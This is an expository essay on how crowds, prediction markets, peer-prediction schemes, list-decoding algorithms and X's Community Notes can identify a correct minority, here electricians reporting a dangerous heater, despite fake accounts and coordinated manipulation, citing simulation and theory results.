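*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* describes a market in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose that twenty electricians each own 0.1% of the money and are sure that the manufacturer will have to recall the heater, while everyone else gives this a 5% chance. The price is then 6.9%, which is below the 10% at which the safety office would open an inquiry. Without the electricians, a single trader who owned a tenth of the money and had never seen the heater could raise the price from 5% to 14.5% by betting as if a recall were certain.

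Similarly, in simulations from *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), a rich trader with a biased opinion shifted the price in proportion to their share of the market's capital. The distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the price or learned slowly.

Over many questions, a rich trader who bets badly loses money to better-informed traders, and influence shifts to those who know more. But this works only if traders cannot bring in money from outside the market. A manufacturer can replace its losses with money from heater sales, and the bound on the market's error no longer holds if one trader can keep adding money. The shift in influence also cannot help the electricians if the heater is the only question they know anything about.

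A market could limit how much each person may bet. The American exchange PredictIt had a limit of $850, and *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares it with exchanges that had no such limit. Over the last month of the 2024 campaign, Trump's average chance of winning was 53% on PredictIt, 57–60% on the other exchanges, and 50–51% in forecasts based on polls. The exchanges without a limit were the most accurate. On one of them, Kalshi, traders whose bets did not follow their politics accounted for most of the volume, so the partisan hopes of casual traders had little effect on the price.

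This suggests that the heaviest traders were better informed, or at least less biased, than the average trader. However, the comparison covers one election, which Trump won, so any forecast that leaned further towards him would have scored better, whatever the reason. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* points out that much of the research that found prediction markets accurate used markets with strict limits on each trader, so those findings may not apply to markets without limits.

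A limit per person also brings back the problem of fake identities. Théo used at least four accounts, and Samaa TV reported a later count of 11. With no limit on bets, the extra accounts gave Théo no more influence per dollar, but under a limit of $850, each one would have let Théo bet another $850.

Real money may not be essential. Manifold's forecasts have been about as accurate as those of exchanges that use cash, and Rasooly and Rozzi cite research that found motivated, knowledgeable traders to be more important than money. A site could give all its users the same amount of play money and let accurate forecasters accumulate more. This would resemble the Influence Limiter and share its weakness, because fake accounts become worth creating again if every new account comes with free play money.

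### Settling the bet

Like a track record, a market needs an outcome, and it works less well when the outcome is far away. Page and Clemen (2013) found that prices were reasonably accurate shortly before a market closed but significantly biased for distant events, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced. A trader who corrects such a price has to leave money in the market until the event is decided, and may have better uses for it. If the heater's wire takes years to fail, even electricians who are certain of the fault may not think the bet worthwhile.

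Large bets also give people a reason to tamper with the outcome. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* describes a market on whether Russia had captured a city, with more than $1.3 million at stake. Someone who worked on the map that decided the result allegedly changed it just before the market closed. French authorities are investigating whether someone interfered with weather sensors so that a $119 bet would pay $21,398. Similarly, a trader with a large bet on the heater might bribe the laboratory that tests it.

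Even an accurate price helps only if decision-makers trust it. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), participants acting as managers could base decisions on a market. When the market contained manipulators, the managers underused the information in its prices. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market. If the electricians raised the price, the safety office might still mistake them for the rival manufacturer and do nothing.

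## Finding a correct minority that has no track record

Track records and markets favour people who have already been right or who have money to bet. Twenty electricians who join a review site to report one faulty heater may have neither a track record nor money to bet. The site can still ask them what they expect other people to say, look at how their answers agree across many products, or check a few products itself.

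### When shared evidence misleads a majority

Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, even in a very small group. If three people are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

Now suppose that everyone relies on the same kind of evidence. It is sound on 80% of questions, and each person answers those correctly 70% of the time. It is misleading on the other 20%, and each person answers those correctly only 20% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority in a group of 101 people is almost always right on the first set of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 80% of the time. On the misleading questions, about a fifth of the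 group has the right answer but is outvoted.

*Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a study of how well people match photographs of unfamiliar faces, found that pooling answers helped most on items that about 70% of individuals got right. Pooling could not help on items that most individuals got wrong.

Voting can even make a shared bias worse. When gallery managers and other art professionals judged whether 20th-century artworks cost more than $30,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority vote of the panel recognised such works only about 10% of the time. Every member leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted that knowledge once for each member.

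### The "surprisingly popular" rule

The art experiment comes from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, in which Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule to correct for shared knowledge. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this also know that many others don't.

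Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these two figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, and they consider both possibilities equally likely before consulting their own memory. Someone whose memory suggests yes then gives Philadelphia a 60% chance of being the capital, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and expects 78% of people to say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). Someone whose memory suggests no gives Philadelphia a 20% chance and expects 66% to say yes.

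| | Philadelphia is not the capital (the truth) | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% |
| Answer more common than predicted | No | Yes |

The rule gives the right answer in both columns, while a majority vote produces a yes in both. The rule works because every prediction is a blend of 60% and 90%, so the predictions are too high if the true figure is 60% and too low if it is 90%.

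Prelec and colleagues prove that this works for any question with two possible answers, under these conditions:

- The number of people is very large, and all of them answer honestly.
- Each person has some private evidence. Once the right answer is fixed, one person's evidence reveals nothing more about another's.
- Everyone knows how common each kind of evidence would be under each answer, and reasons correctly from it.
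- Each person votes for the answer they consider more likely, and at least some people vote for the wrong one.

With more than two answers, the proof also requires the people who vote for an answer to be more confident in it than everyone else is. Even then, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the group's evidence, so asking about other people's opinions won't reveal the wire if nobody has opened the heater.

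Asking people how confident they are is not always enough to identify a correct minority. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one-third say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first and yes to the second, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. However, people's predictions of how others will answer differ between the questions. They expect about 81% to say yes to the first and 42% to the second.

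The rule would also help the electricians. Suppose the eighty satisfied customers expect 5% of raters to call the heater dangerous, while the twenty electricians, who know that few people open the casing, expect 20%. The average prediction is 8%, but the actual share is 20%, so the rule selects "dangerous".

### Experiments on facts and forecasts

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for trivia, perhaps because people had little idea what others would say. For 81% of the trivia questions, the average prediction of others' answers was close to an even split.

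The majority was often wrong on these questions, so the rule had many errors to correct. The state-capital questions always named the state's largest city, a tempting wrong answer, and the researchers chose the trivia so that most people in a pilot test got about half of the questions wrong. The rule would probably help less on ordinary questions, where majorities are right more often.

Forecasts are a harder test, because nobody knows the answer yet. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies. The table shows the share of correct forecasts.

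| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students in the study | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections in 2018 | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

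The rule did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown some knowledge, and worse among those who only claimed to have it. The gains are small enough that they could be luck. Among the top scorers on the politics quiz, the rule called three and a half more races correctly than the majority vote, counting ties as half. FiveThirtyEight, a statistical forecasting site, did better than both methods in all three studies. In an earlier football study by Lee and colleagues, the rule did worse than a majority vote.

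A likely reason for the weaker results is that no known fact settles an upcoming game. In the Harrisburg example, some people know such a fact and also know that others have missed it. The electricians' discovery is more like that example than like a football forecast, so the better results may be more relevant to hidden faults.

The rule seems less useful for groups of AI models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that in their model of how language models answer questions, a version of the rule has no advantage over a majority vote on average. They estimate the predictions from how often the models' answers coincide. They attribute this lack of advantage to language models having less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people.

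### When attackers answer too

Twenty fake accounts can copy both the answers and the predictions of twenty electricians, and the surprisingly popular rule would then classify a safe heater as dangerous. The argument from identical reports therefore still applies even with a second question.

Attackers can do more harm by lying about their predictions. Suppose 95 honest customers all call a heater safe and expect 5% of raters to disagree, while five fake accounts report danger and predict that nobody else will. Then 5% of the answers are "dangerous", which exceeds the average prediction of 4.75%, so five accounts are enough to change the result, compared with 51 under a majority vote. If the customers expected only 1% to disagree, a single fake account among the hundred raters would be enough.

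False predictions can also make the rule reject a correct minority's answer. In the example where the rule helped the electricians, suppose the manufacturer adds 13 accounts that call the heater safe and predict that everyone will call it dangerous. The share of raters who report danger falls to 17.7%, while the average predicted share rises from 8% to 18.6%. Because fewer raters now report danger than predicted, the rule picks "safe", even though the electricians' answers haven't changed.

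Prelec and colleagues recognised that people might submit dishonestly low predictions to help their preferred answer. To discourage this, they suggest paying people through the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec had invented earlier. It rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. But attackers don't have to make bad predictions. If twenty fake accounts report danger and copy the customers' prediction of 5%, each earns ln(20/5), or about 1.39, for its answer. Each honest customer earns ln(80/95), or about −0.17. The payments make honesty the best choice for one person when everyone else is honest, so they offer little protection against a coordinated group.

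Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, designed a version for voters who care about the result. In their example, a university department votes on whether to hire a candidate. Some members always want to hire, some never do, and the rest want to hire only if the candidate is good. Voters report their preferences and predictions, and the method uses a median so that fewer than half of them would want a different result. Those voters can only push the result further from what they want.

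This method requires everyone to know how many voters of each type there are. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that, without this knowledge, no method can both remove every group's reason to lie and reliably choose what the majority would want if it knew the truth. A department may know its members well enough to use this method, but a review site doesn't know how many of its accounts belong to a rival manufacturer.

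*Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (Kong, 2021) shows that the rule can also fail when everyone distorts their answers in the same way. In Kong's example, each person privately knows whether a product is good, so-so or bad, but reports at random with probabilities that depend on the truth. If the product is so-so, 56% report "good", 34% "so-so" and 10% "bad". Averaged over equal numbers of good, so-so and bad products, only 8% of reports are "bad", so the most surprisingly popular answer is "bad", which is wrong.

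Kong's remedy compares the answers to several similar questions and groups the questions whose answers have similar patterns. It works despite such distortions if enough people answer each question, because a consistent distortion changes all the patterns in the same way. People could also swap the labels and call every good product bad. No method can detect this from the answers alone, so Kong uses a few questions with known answers to correct the labels. This reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who answers honestly about every product except one heater, because that distortion isn't consistent.

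Neither Prelec and colleagues nor Rutchick and colleagues included attackers in their experiments, so the case against the rule here rests on calculation and theory. In the Philadelphia example, the people who correctly said no also predicted others' answers better. They predicted 66% and the people who said yes predicted 78%, when the true figure was 60%. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses such predictions to look for experts when nobody knows the forecasters' past performance. But a platform can't safely assume that good predictors are experts, because an attacker who controls twenty accounts knows how those accounts will vote and may predict the total better than any expert.

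### Judging raters by agreement

Peer prediction pays people for answering questions that nobody will check, based on how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest version pays $1 if your answer matches that of another rater chosen at random. If 19 of the other 99 raters report danger and 80 report "safe", an electrician who sees danger can expect to earn about 19 cents by reporting it and about 81 cents by falsely reporting "safe".

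Better versions reward answers that match more often on the same question than on unrelated ones. If only 2% of reports about other products mention danger, a 19% chance of a match is unusually high, so the electricians would earn a reward, as would twenty fake accounts.

*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) calculates how many attackers one such scheme can withstand. If honest raters are as accurate as possible given the evidence, telling the truth is in a rater's interest as long as attackers make up less than half of the group. The limit falls when honest raters make avoidable mistakes. For example, if the best possible judge would misclassify 10% of safe heaters and 10% of dangerous ones, but honest raters misclassify 30% of each, attackers must make up less than a third of the group. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (2021) points out that much of the earlier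 theory assumes a uniform crowd, but real crowds mix experts and non-experts in unknown proportions.

A platform can also use agreement to decide how much each rater's vote should count. If it knew everyone's accuracy, it could use the weights that Ai and colleagues prove are best for independent raters. For a question with two answers, a rater who is right with probability *x* gets a weight of ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Someone who is right half the time gets zero, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters but not six.

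The Dawid–Skene method estimates these accuracies without knowing any answers. In a simple version, it works as follows.

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they agree with those guesses.
3. Count the votes again, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

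Kong notes that the method needs many answers from each person and usually assumes that people's reports are independent conditional on the right answer. Under this assumption, agreement is a sign of accuracy, because people who make separate mistakes rarely give the same wrong answers.

If people share a mistake, the method can give them more weight for it. Suppose eight heaters go on sale. Four rattle, which is harmless, and four have a dangerous wire, including two of the ones that rattle. Eighty customers call every rattling heater dangerous and the rest safe, while twenty electricians look at the wires and get all eight right. The majority's answers are the customers' answers, so the method estimates the customers' accuracy at 100%, though they are right about only half the heaters. The electricians agree with them on four heaters, so their estimated accuracy is 50%, which gives them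 a weight of zero. Counting again changes nothing, because the customers now have all the weight.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) considers attackers who give identical wrong answers on some items and correct answers on the rest. Electricians who agree with everyone about kettles and disagree about one heater leave the same pattern, so a method that learned to remove such attackers might also remove the electricians.

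Agreement is more informative when raters have different weaknesses. Ai and colleagues report that weights estimated from agreement beat majority voting for groups of language models on standard tests. But models that learned from similar data may share errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of 15 models on 254 forecasting questions, predicts that pooling helps only if the models' answers are diverse enough.

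### A short list of answers

All these methods return a single answer. If reliable raters may be a minority, a safer approach is to return several candidates and then check which is right. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study this approach for data in which a fraction α is real and the rest may be anything at all. They use two definitions:

- A problem is (*m*, ε) *list-decodably solvable* if an efficient algorithm can return at most *m* answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth.
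- In the *semi-verified* model, the algorithm receives the untrusted data and also *k* verified data points, which are certain to come from the same source as the real data.

When α is one half, the false data may look exactly like the real data, except that their average is far from the real one. No algorithm can then identify the real half, but an algorithm can return both averages. If α is 20%, at most five groups of the required size can exist without overlapping, so the list of averages can still be short. Attackers can shift the answer only a little if they imitate the honest data closely, and if they stay far from it, their data form a separate group.

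Charikar and colleagues explain that about log(*m*) verified points should be enough to choose among *m* candidates. This reduces the checking needed when there are many things to learn at once. If the safety office has a thousand heaters to judge, checking a few could show whose judgments to trust on the rest. With only one heater, the candidates are "safe" and "dangerous", so the list is no help, and checking the heater would answer the question without it.

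*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) had already applied the idea to crowdsourced ratings. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning they broadly agree with the manager about which items are better and make independent errors. The others may work together and know every reliable rater's answers. The method has four steps.

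1. Give each rater a random selection of items to rate.
2. Estimate which items each rater would put in the top fraction β. Two raters rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm fills the gaps by looking for opinions that many raters could share.
3. After everyone else has finished, have the manager rate a few random items.
4. Find the raters whose estimated lists fit the manager's ratings best, and combine their lists.

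Every estimated list has the same length, so a spammer cannot gain extra influence by giving top marks to half of the items. The method needs the manager because attackers could copy the reliable raters' pattern of answers and apply it to different items. If reliable raters are a minority, no one could then tell from the ratings alone which group is reliable.

With 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Each rater must supply a number of ratings proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), and the manager must supply a number proportional to 1/(βε²), up to a logarithmic factor. Neither number grows with the number of raters and items, provided those two grow together.

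The first formula is far from practical. If 20% of raters are reliable, the target is the top 10% of items and the error is 0.1, it gives 12.5 million ratings per rater, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The manager's number, including the logarithm, is about 6,200. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number of ratings per rater could probably be lower, while the manager's number is close to the minimum.

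Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how small a reliable minority can be and still be useful. Suppose each rater gives yes-or-no answers about ten random items, and reliable raters make no mistakes. If reliable raters make up more than 1/1,024 of the total, nearly all the right answers can be recovered by checking a fixed number of items, however many items there are. The threshold is 1/1,024 because ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible patterns. Below this share, the other raters can make every pattern equally common, so the data contain no information, but above it the right pattern must be more common than chance. However, there must be more than *n*¹⁰ raters for *n* items, which is more than 10²⁰ raters for 100 items.

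### Accuracy and the length of the list

Until recently, a short list came with a large error. When the real data follow a bell curve around an unknown average, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, methods with short lists leave an error of at least about √log(1/α), however much data they have. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list can achieve any desired error ε. The list needs about

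exp(log²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates, with an unknown constant in the exponent. They also proved that no method can do with many fewer.

If the constant is 1 and a quarter of the data are real, an error of 0.5 requires about 2,200 candidates, and an error of 0.25 requires more than 20 trillion. The trusted sample grows much more slowly, from roughly 31 points to roughly 490, because it depends on the logarithm of the list's length. These numbers do not depend on how many quantities the average contains. Estimating 10,000 quantities to a total error of 0.5 from trusted data alone would take about 40,000 points. The result applies only to bell-shaped data of this kind, which star ratings are not, but it shows how much one can learn from mostly false data with a small trusted sample.

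### Choosing among three rankings

Suppose a safety office has ratings of 1,000 heaters, and a list-decoding method returns three rankings from safest to most dangerous. The office does not know that the first comes from customers, the second from electricians and the third from a rival manufacturer's fake accounts. Its inspectors open four heaters chosen at random and find that P is the safest, followed by Q, R and S.

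| Checked heater, safest first | Place in ranking 1 | Place in ranking 2 | Place in ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 90 | 950 |
| Q | 120 | 480 | 400 |
| R | 610 | 430 | 20 |
| S | 250 | 870 | 310 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The second ranking fits best, although it has Q and R in the wrong order. The office can now use it for the 996 heaters it hasn't opened. The electricians didn't need a track record or any money, and the number of customers who disagreed with them made no difference.

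Four heaters are too few for much confidence, since a worthless ranking would get half of the pairs right on average. Suppose the office opens 20 heaters and compares them in ten separate pairs. A worthless ranking would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. With two worthless candidate rankings, the chance that either would do so is about 0.2%. Each doubling of the number of worthless candidates requires only one more pair to keep this chance the same, so the necessary sample grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

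### Who checks the sample, and what it covers

The guarantee depends on how good the check is. If the office's inspectors used each heater for a week without opening the casing, they would choose the customers' ranking. Steinhardt and colleagues define a reliable rater as one who broadly agrees with the manager, so their method recovers roughly what the manager would have said about every item, including any mistakes the manager shares with the majority.

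For matters of taste, this dependence can be useful. Meister and Valiant describe a company that has a large customer survey and wants to know what students like. It could ask a few students about some random products and use their answers to find the students' preferences in the survey. The sample indicates whose opinion the company wants, but it isn't evidence that this opinion is more correct than anyone else's.

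The choice of items must also stay secret until the ratings are in. If the rival knew which 20 heaters the office would open, its fake accounts could rate those honestly and lie about the other 980. Steinhardt and colleagues prevent this by having the manager rate last. Gold sets, which are questions with known answers that platforms use to test their workers, have the same problem, because workers who share information can learn to recognise the questions. Many tasks, such as translating a paragraph, also have no single right answer.

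A random sample can easily miss the one item in dispute. Suppose the fake accounts copy the electricians' ranking, except that they put the rival's dangerous heater in first place. A random check of 20 heaters out of 1,000 has a 98% chance of missing that heater, in which case the two rankings would score the same. The theorems don't rule this out, because they limit the average error or the share of wrong answers, and one heater in a thousand barely affects either.

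Meister and Valiant give an example in which no choice of method would help. In its simplest form, the ratings rule out more than one dangerous heater among the thousand, but finding it, or establishing that there isn't one, may require opening nearly all of them.

Checking the items that people disagree about is more efficient. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) describes a way to do this when training a classifier, a program that sorts items into two categories, even if most of the workers labeling the examples are attackers. If at least 20% of workers are reliable and each is wrong at most 1% of the time, the others cannot push agreement on a wrong answer above 80.2%. The method therefore accepts any answer with more support than that. It sends some of the remaining items to a trusted expert and removes the workers who got them wrong. Attackers must either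 give the right answer or create a disagreement that may expose them. The number of expert checks does not grow with the amount of data.

In the original heater example, 80% of raters said "safe", which is just below the threshold, so the heater would be eligible for a check, which would find the wire. But with 15 electricians instead of 20, agreement would be 85%, and the method would accept the wrong answer unchecked. The designer has to assume a minimum size for the correct minority, much as a robust rule has to assume a maximum number of attackers. Assuming a smaller minority protects more people like the electricians but also sends more items to the expert.

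Removing everyone who was wrong would also exclude the eighty customers from rating later products, including those they understand perfectly well. The limit on the number of checks assumes a fixed pool of workers, but an attacker who loses twenty fake accounts can open twenty more. On a site where anyone can join, attackers could keep creating disagreements and use up the inspectors' time.

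## Requiring agreement between opposed camps: Community Notes

When a platform has more disputes than its experts can check, it can look at who agrees. If people who usually disagree approve of the same item, their politics can't explain it, so their approval is better evidence of quality than the same number of votes from one side. *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls this approach bridging and proposes it for social media feeds and for governance more generally. The simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes, divides people into groups and ranks each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. X's Community Notes infers the camps from the ratings.

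### How X scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain that the algorithm then looks for numbers that bring each rating as close as possible to

overall level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

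The overall level is the same for every rating. A viewpoint is a position on a line with zero in the middle, so the product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm gives similar positions to raters who judge the same notes alike, without any preset meaning for the line. Because politics causes most of the disagreement, the line runs roughly from political left to right.

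Many sets of numbers would fit the ratings about equally well. The algorithm chooses the set with the smallest total of squared error plus penalties. The penalties are 0.15 times the square of each leniency or helpfulness score and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the weight on helpfulness is five times the weight on viewpoint, the algorithm attributes an approval to a shared viewpoint, rather than to the note's helpfulness, wherever a shared viewpoint fits the ratings.

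In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm publishes a note if its helpfulness score is above 0.4 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. A filter also discards all of a person's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match the algorithm's verdicts.

The live system has more safeguards. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), which X staff helped to write, reports that a note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side. X also looks for accounts that vote together and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.

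### Fifty approvals from one camp

Suppose everyone in camp A has a viewpoint of 1 and everyone in camp B has a viewpoint of −1. The overall level and each rater's leniency are both 0.17, the values Selvam and colleagues use. An approval is a rating of 1, so subtracting these two terms leaves 0.66 to be explained by the note.

If fifty members of A approve a note and nobody in B rates it, its helpfulness *h* and viewpoint *v* must add up to about 0.66. The algorithm chooses the values with the smallest penalty, 0.15*h*² + 0.03*v*², which makes *v* five times as large as *h*. The helpfulness score is therefore 0.11, and a million more approvals from A would not raise it.

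If five members of each camp approve the note, its viewpoint can't explain the ratings. Any nonzero viewpoint score would improve the fit for one camp and worsen it for the other, so the algorithm has to attribute the approval to the note's helpfulness.

| Ratings | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Passes both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 approvals from A | 0.11 | 0.55 | No |
| 5 approvals from each camp | 0.65 | 0 | Yes |
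| 50 approvals from A, 5 from B | 0.65 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 50 approvals from A, 5 rejections from B | 0.16 | 0.50 | No |

These scores apply the penalties once per note. Selvam and colleagues explain that X's production system multiplies the penalties by the average number of ratings per note, which was about 69 in their data. This lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, so a note would need about eight approvals from each camp to pass 0.4. A note with fifty approvals from only one camp would still score just 0.11.

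When both camps supply plenty of ratings, the score in this example is about 0.34 below the average of their approval rates. A note therefore needs an average approval of about 74%, regardless of the camps' sizes. If everyone in A approves, approval from 48% of B is enough. Ranking notes by the lower of the two approval rates would not let strong support in one camp make up for weaker support in the other.

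### Accuracy and trust

The algorithm's developers introduced it in *Birdwatch* (2022), titled after the programme's original name. Their surveys showed that it was better than an algorithm without bridging at selecting notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful.

There is some evidence that the notes are accurate as well as helpful. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, cites research in which published notes tended to be accurate, at least in some subject areas. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* cites findings that people on both sides of politics trust the notes more than labels written by a platform, and that posts attract less engagement once a note appears. It also cites experiments in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers.

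This is a good record for a system with no staff deciding what is true. But the accuracy of published notes is weak evidence of how many accurate notes the system holds back. A system that publishes only notes both camps accept should make few embarrassing mistakes, even if it leaves most falsehoods uncorrected.

### Most notes never appear

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so about 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed.

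Other counts are similar. Selvam and colleagues found that in January 2025 X rated 7.9% of all notes helpful and 4.0% not helpful, while the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that 10.85% of 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings were published. The published share was 27.2% for notes about scams, which both camps dislike, and 6.3% for notes about Israel and Gaza.

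Notes that do appear are often late. Truong and colleagues cite a study by Mohammadi and colleagues that found an average delay of 26 hours. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a note attached within 12 hours reduces reposts by about 50%, but one attached after about 48 hours reduces them by less than 10%.

In small communities, notes may also get too few ratings to be published. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated a publication rate of 11.68% for Greek notes, close to the overall figure. Greek notes were published less often because too few people had rated them, not because the rule treated them worse overall.

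A low publication rate is not a failure if most notes are poor. But *Community Notes* (the study) also cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not get enough agreement to appear.

Chuai and colleagues also blame polarised voting for many of the disappearances. When a note appeared, the number of ratings rose by 39%. Raters who usually agreed with its author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less so. The latter supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display, but leaving them out raised scores more for notes that had disappeared than for other notes.

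One of their arguments is that displayed notes kept receiving more approvals than rejections, so poor quality is an unlikely explanation. This is weak, because a note that only the larger camp likes would show the same pattern, and the algorithm is designed to discount that kind of support. A better argument is that opponents turned against notes that linked to high-quality sources, though some of those opponents may have noticed a real mistake.

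### Simulations with known answers

On X, nobody knows for certain which notes deserve to appear. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each true values for the quantities in the formula, and ran X's published code on the resulting 1.84 million ratings. They copied the uneven pattern of ratings from real data, so less than 1% of the possible rater-note pairs had a rating.

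The algorithm held back only 1.3% of helpful notes in a smaller test where 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes. With realistic, sparse ratings, it held back more than 40%, although the paper's discussion gives 30–40% for the most favourable conditions. The share passed 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. The smaller test also used a less varied set of notes, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole difference.

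Many of the algorithm's mistakes in favourable conditions were near misses. The notes it published were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that deserved publication. But when the notes were strongly partisan, almost 80% of those published failed the test for helpfulness or neutrality.

Truong and colleagues then added attackers who rejected any note good enough to publish and rated all other notes honestly. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. Attackers who made up about 20% of raters and targeted only one side's notes could block all of them without affecting the other side's. If honest raters were polarised or rated mostly one side's notes, attackers could block 90% of the notes they targeted with as few as 5% of raters.

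So many notes probably fail at about the same point because ratings stop at 1, so an excellent note can't score much higher than a good one that almost everybody approves. In a rough calculation, the simulation's overall level of 0.17 and average leniency of 0.25 leave 0.58 for the note. The penalty reduces this to about 0.50 for a note with an average number of ratings (0.58/1.15). If 12% of raters reject the note, its average rating falls by 0.12 and its score falls to the threshold of 0.40 (0.46/1.15).

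The filter on raters fails at the same point because it compares raters with verdicts that their own ratings have influenced. When attackers are few, helpful notes still pass, so the attackers' rejections conflict with the verdicts and the filter removes nearly all the attackers. When there are enough attackers to keep those notes below 0.4, the attackers' rejections match the verdicts and honest raters' approvals conflict with them. The attackers also rate everything else honestly, so they easily reach two-thirds agreement.

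Even before the filter failed, most of the raters it removed when facing coordinated attackers were honest. Switching it off left the error rates largely unchanged, so its failure is probably more a symptom of the breakdown than its cause. The same filter would strip all influence from an honest minority that disagrees with more than a third of the verdicts, even if that minority was right every time.

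These percentages are not estimates for the live site, which has other safeguards and where attackers can't always tell which notes are good. Selvam and colleagues found a different weakness, which is that a coordinated group can make opposed camps falsely appear to agree. X has since added protection against this.

### Pressure to agree

X also uses its verdicts on notes to decide who may write them. Since September 2022, contributors have had to build up a record of ratings that match those verdicts before they can write notes. They lose the right if X labels at least three of their five most recent notes unhelpful.

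Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters in the smaller camp also moved away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

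They conclude that minority raters had started to anticipate the majority's verdict. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that an algorithmic intervention reduced polarisation. Ratings alone can't show which account is right, because people who have been persuaded and people who are hiding their disagreement give the same ratings. X also relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the time of the 2022 change, which makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable.

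If Alimohammadi and colleagues are right, the pressure to agree undermines bridging, because the algorithm treats approval from the other camp as strong evidence, but a rater who approves a note to protect their own record adds no evidence.

### Giving better raters more weight

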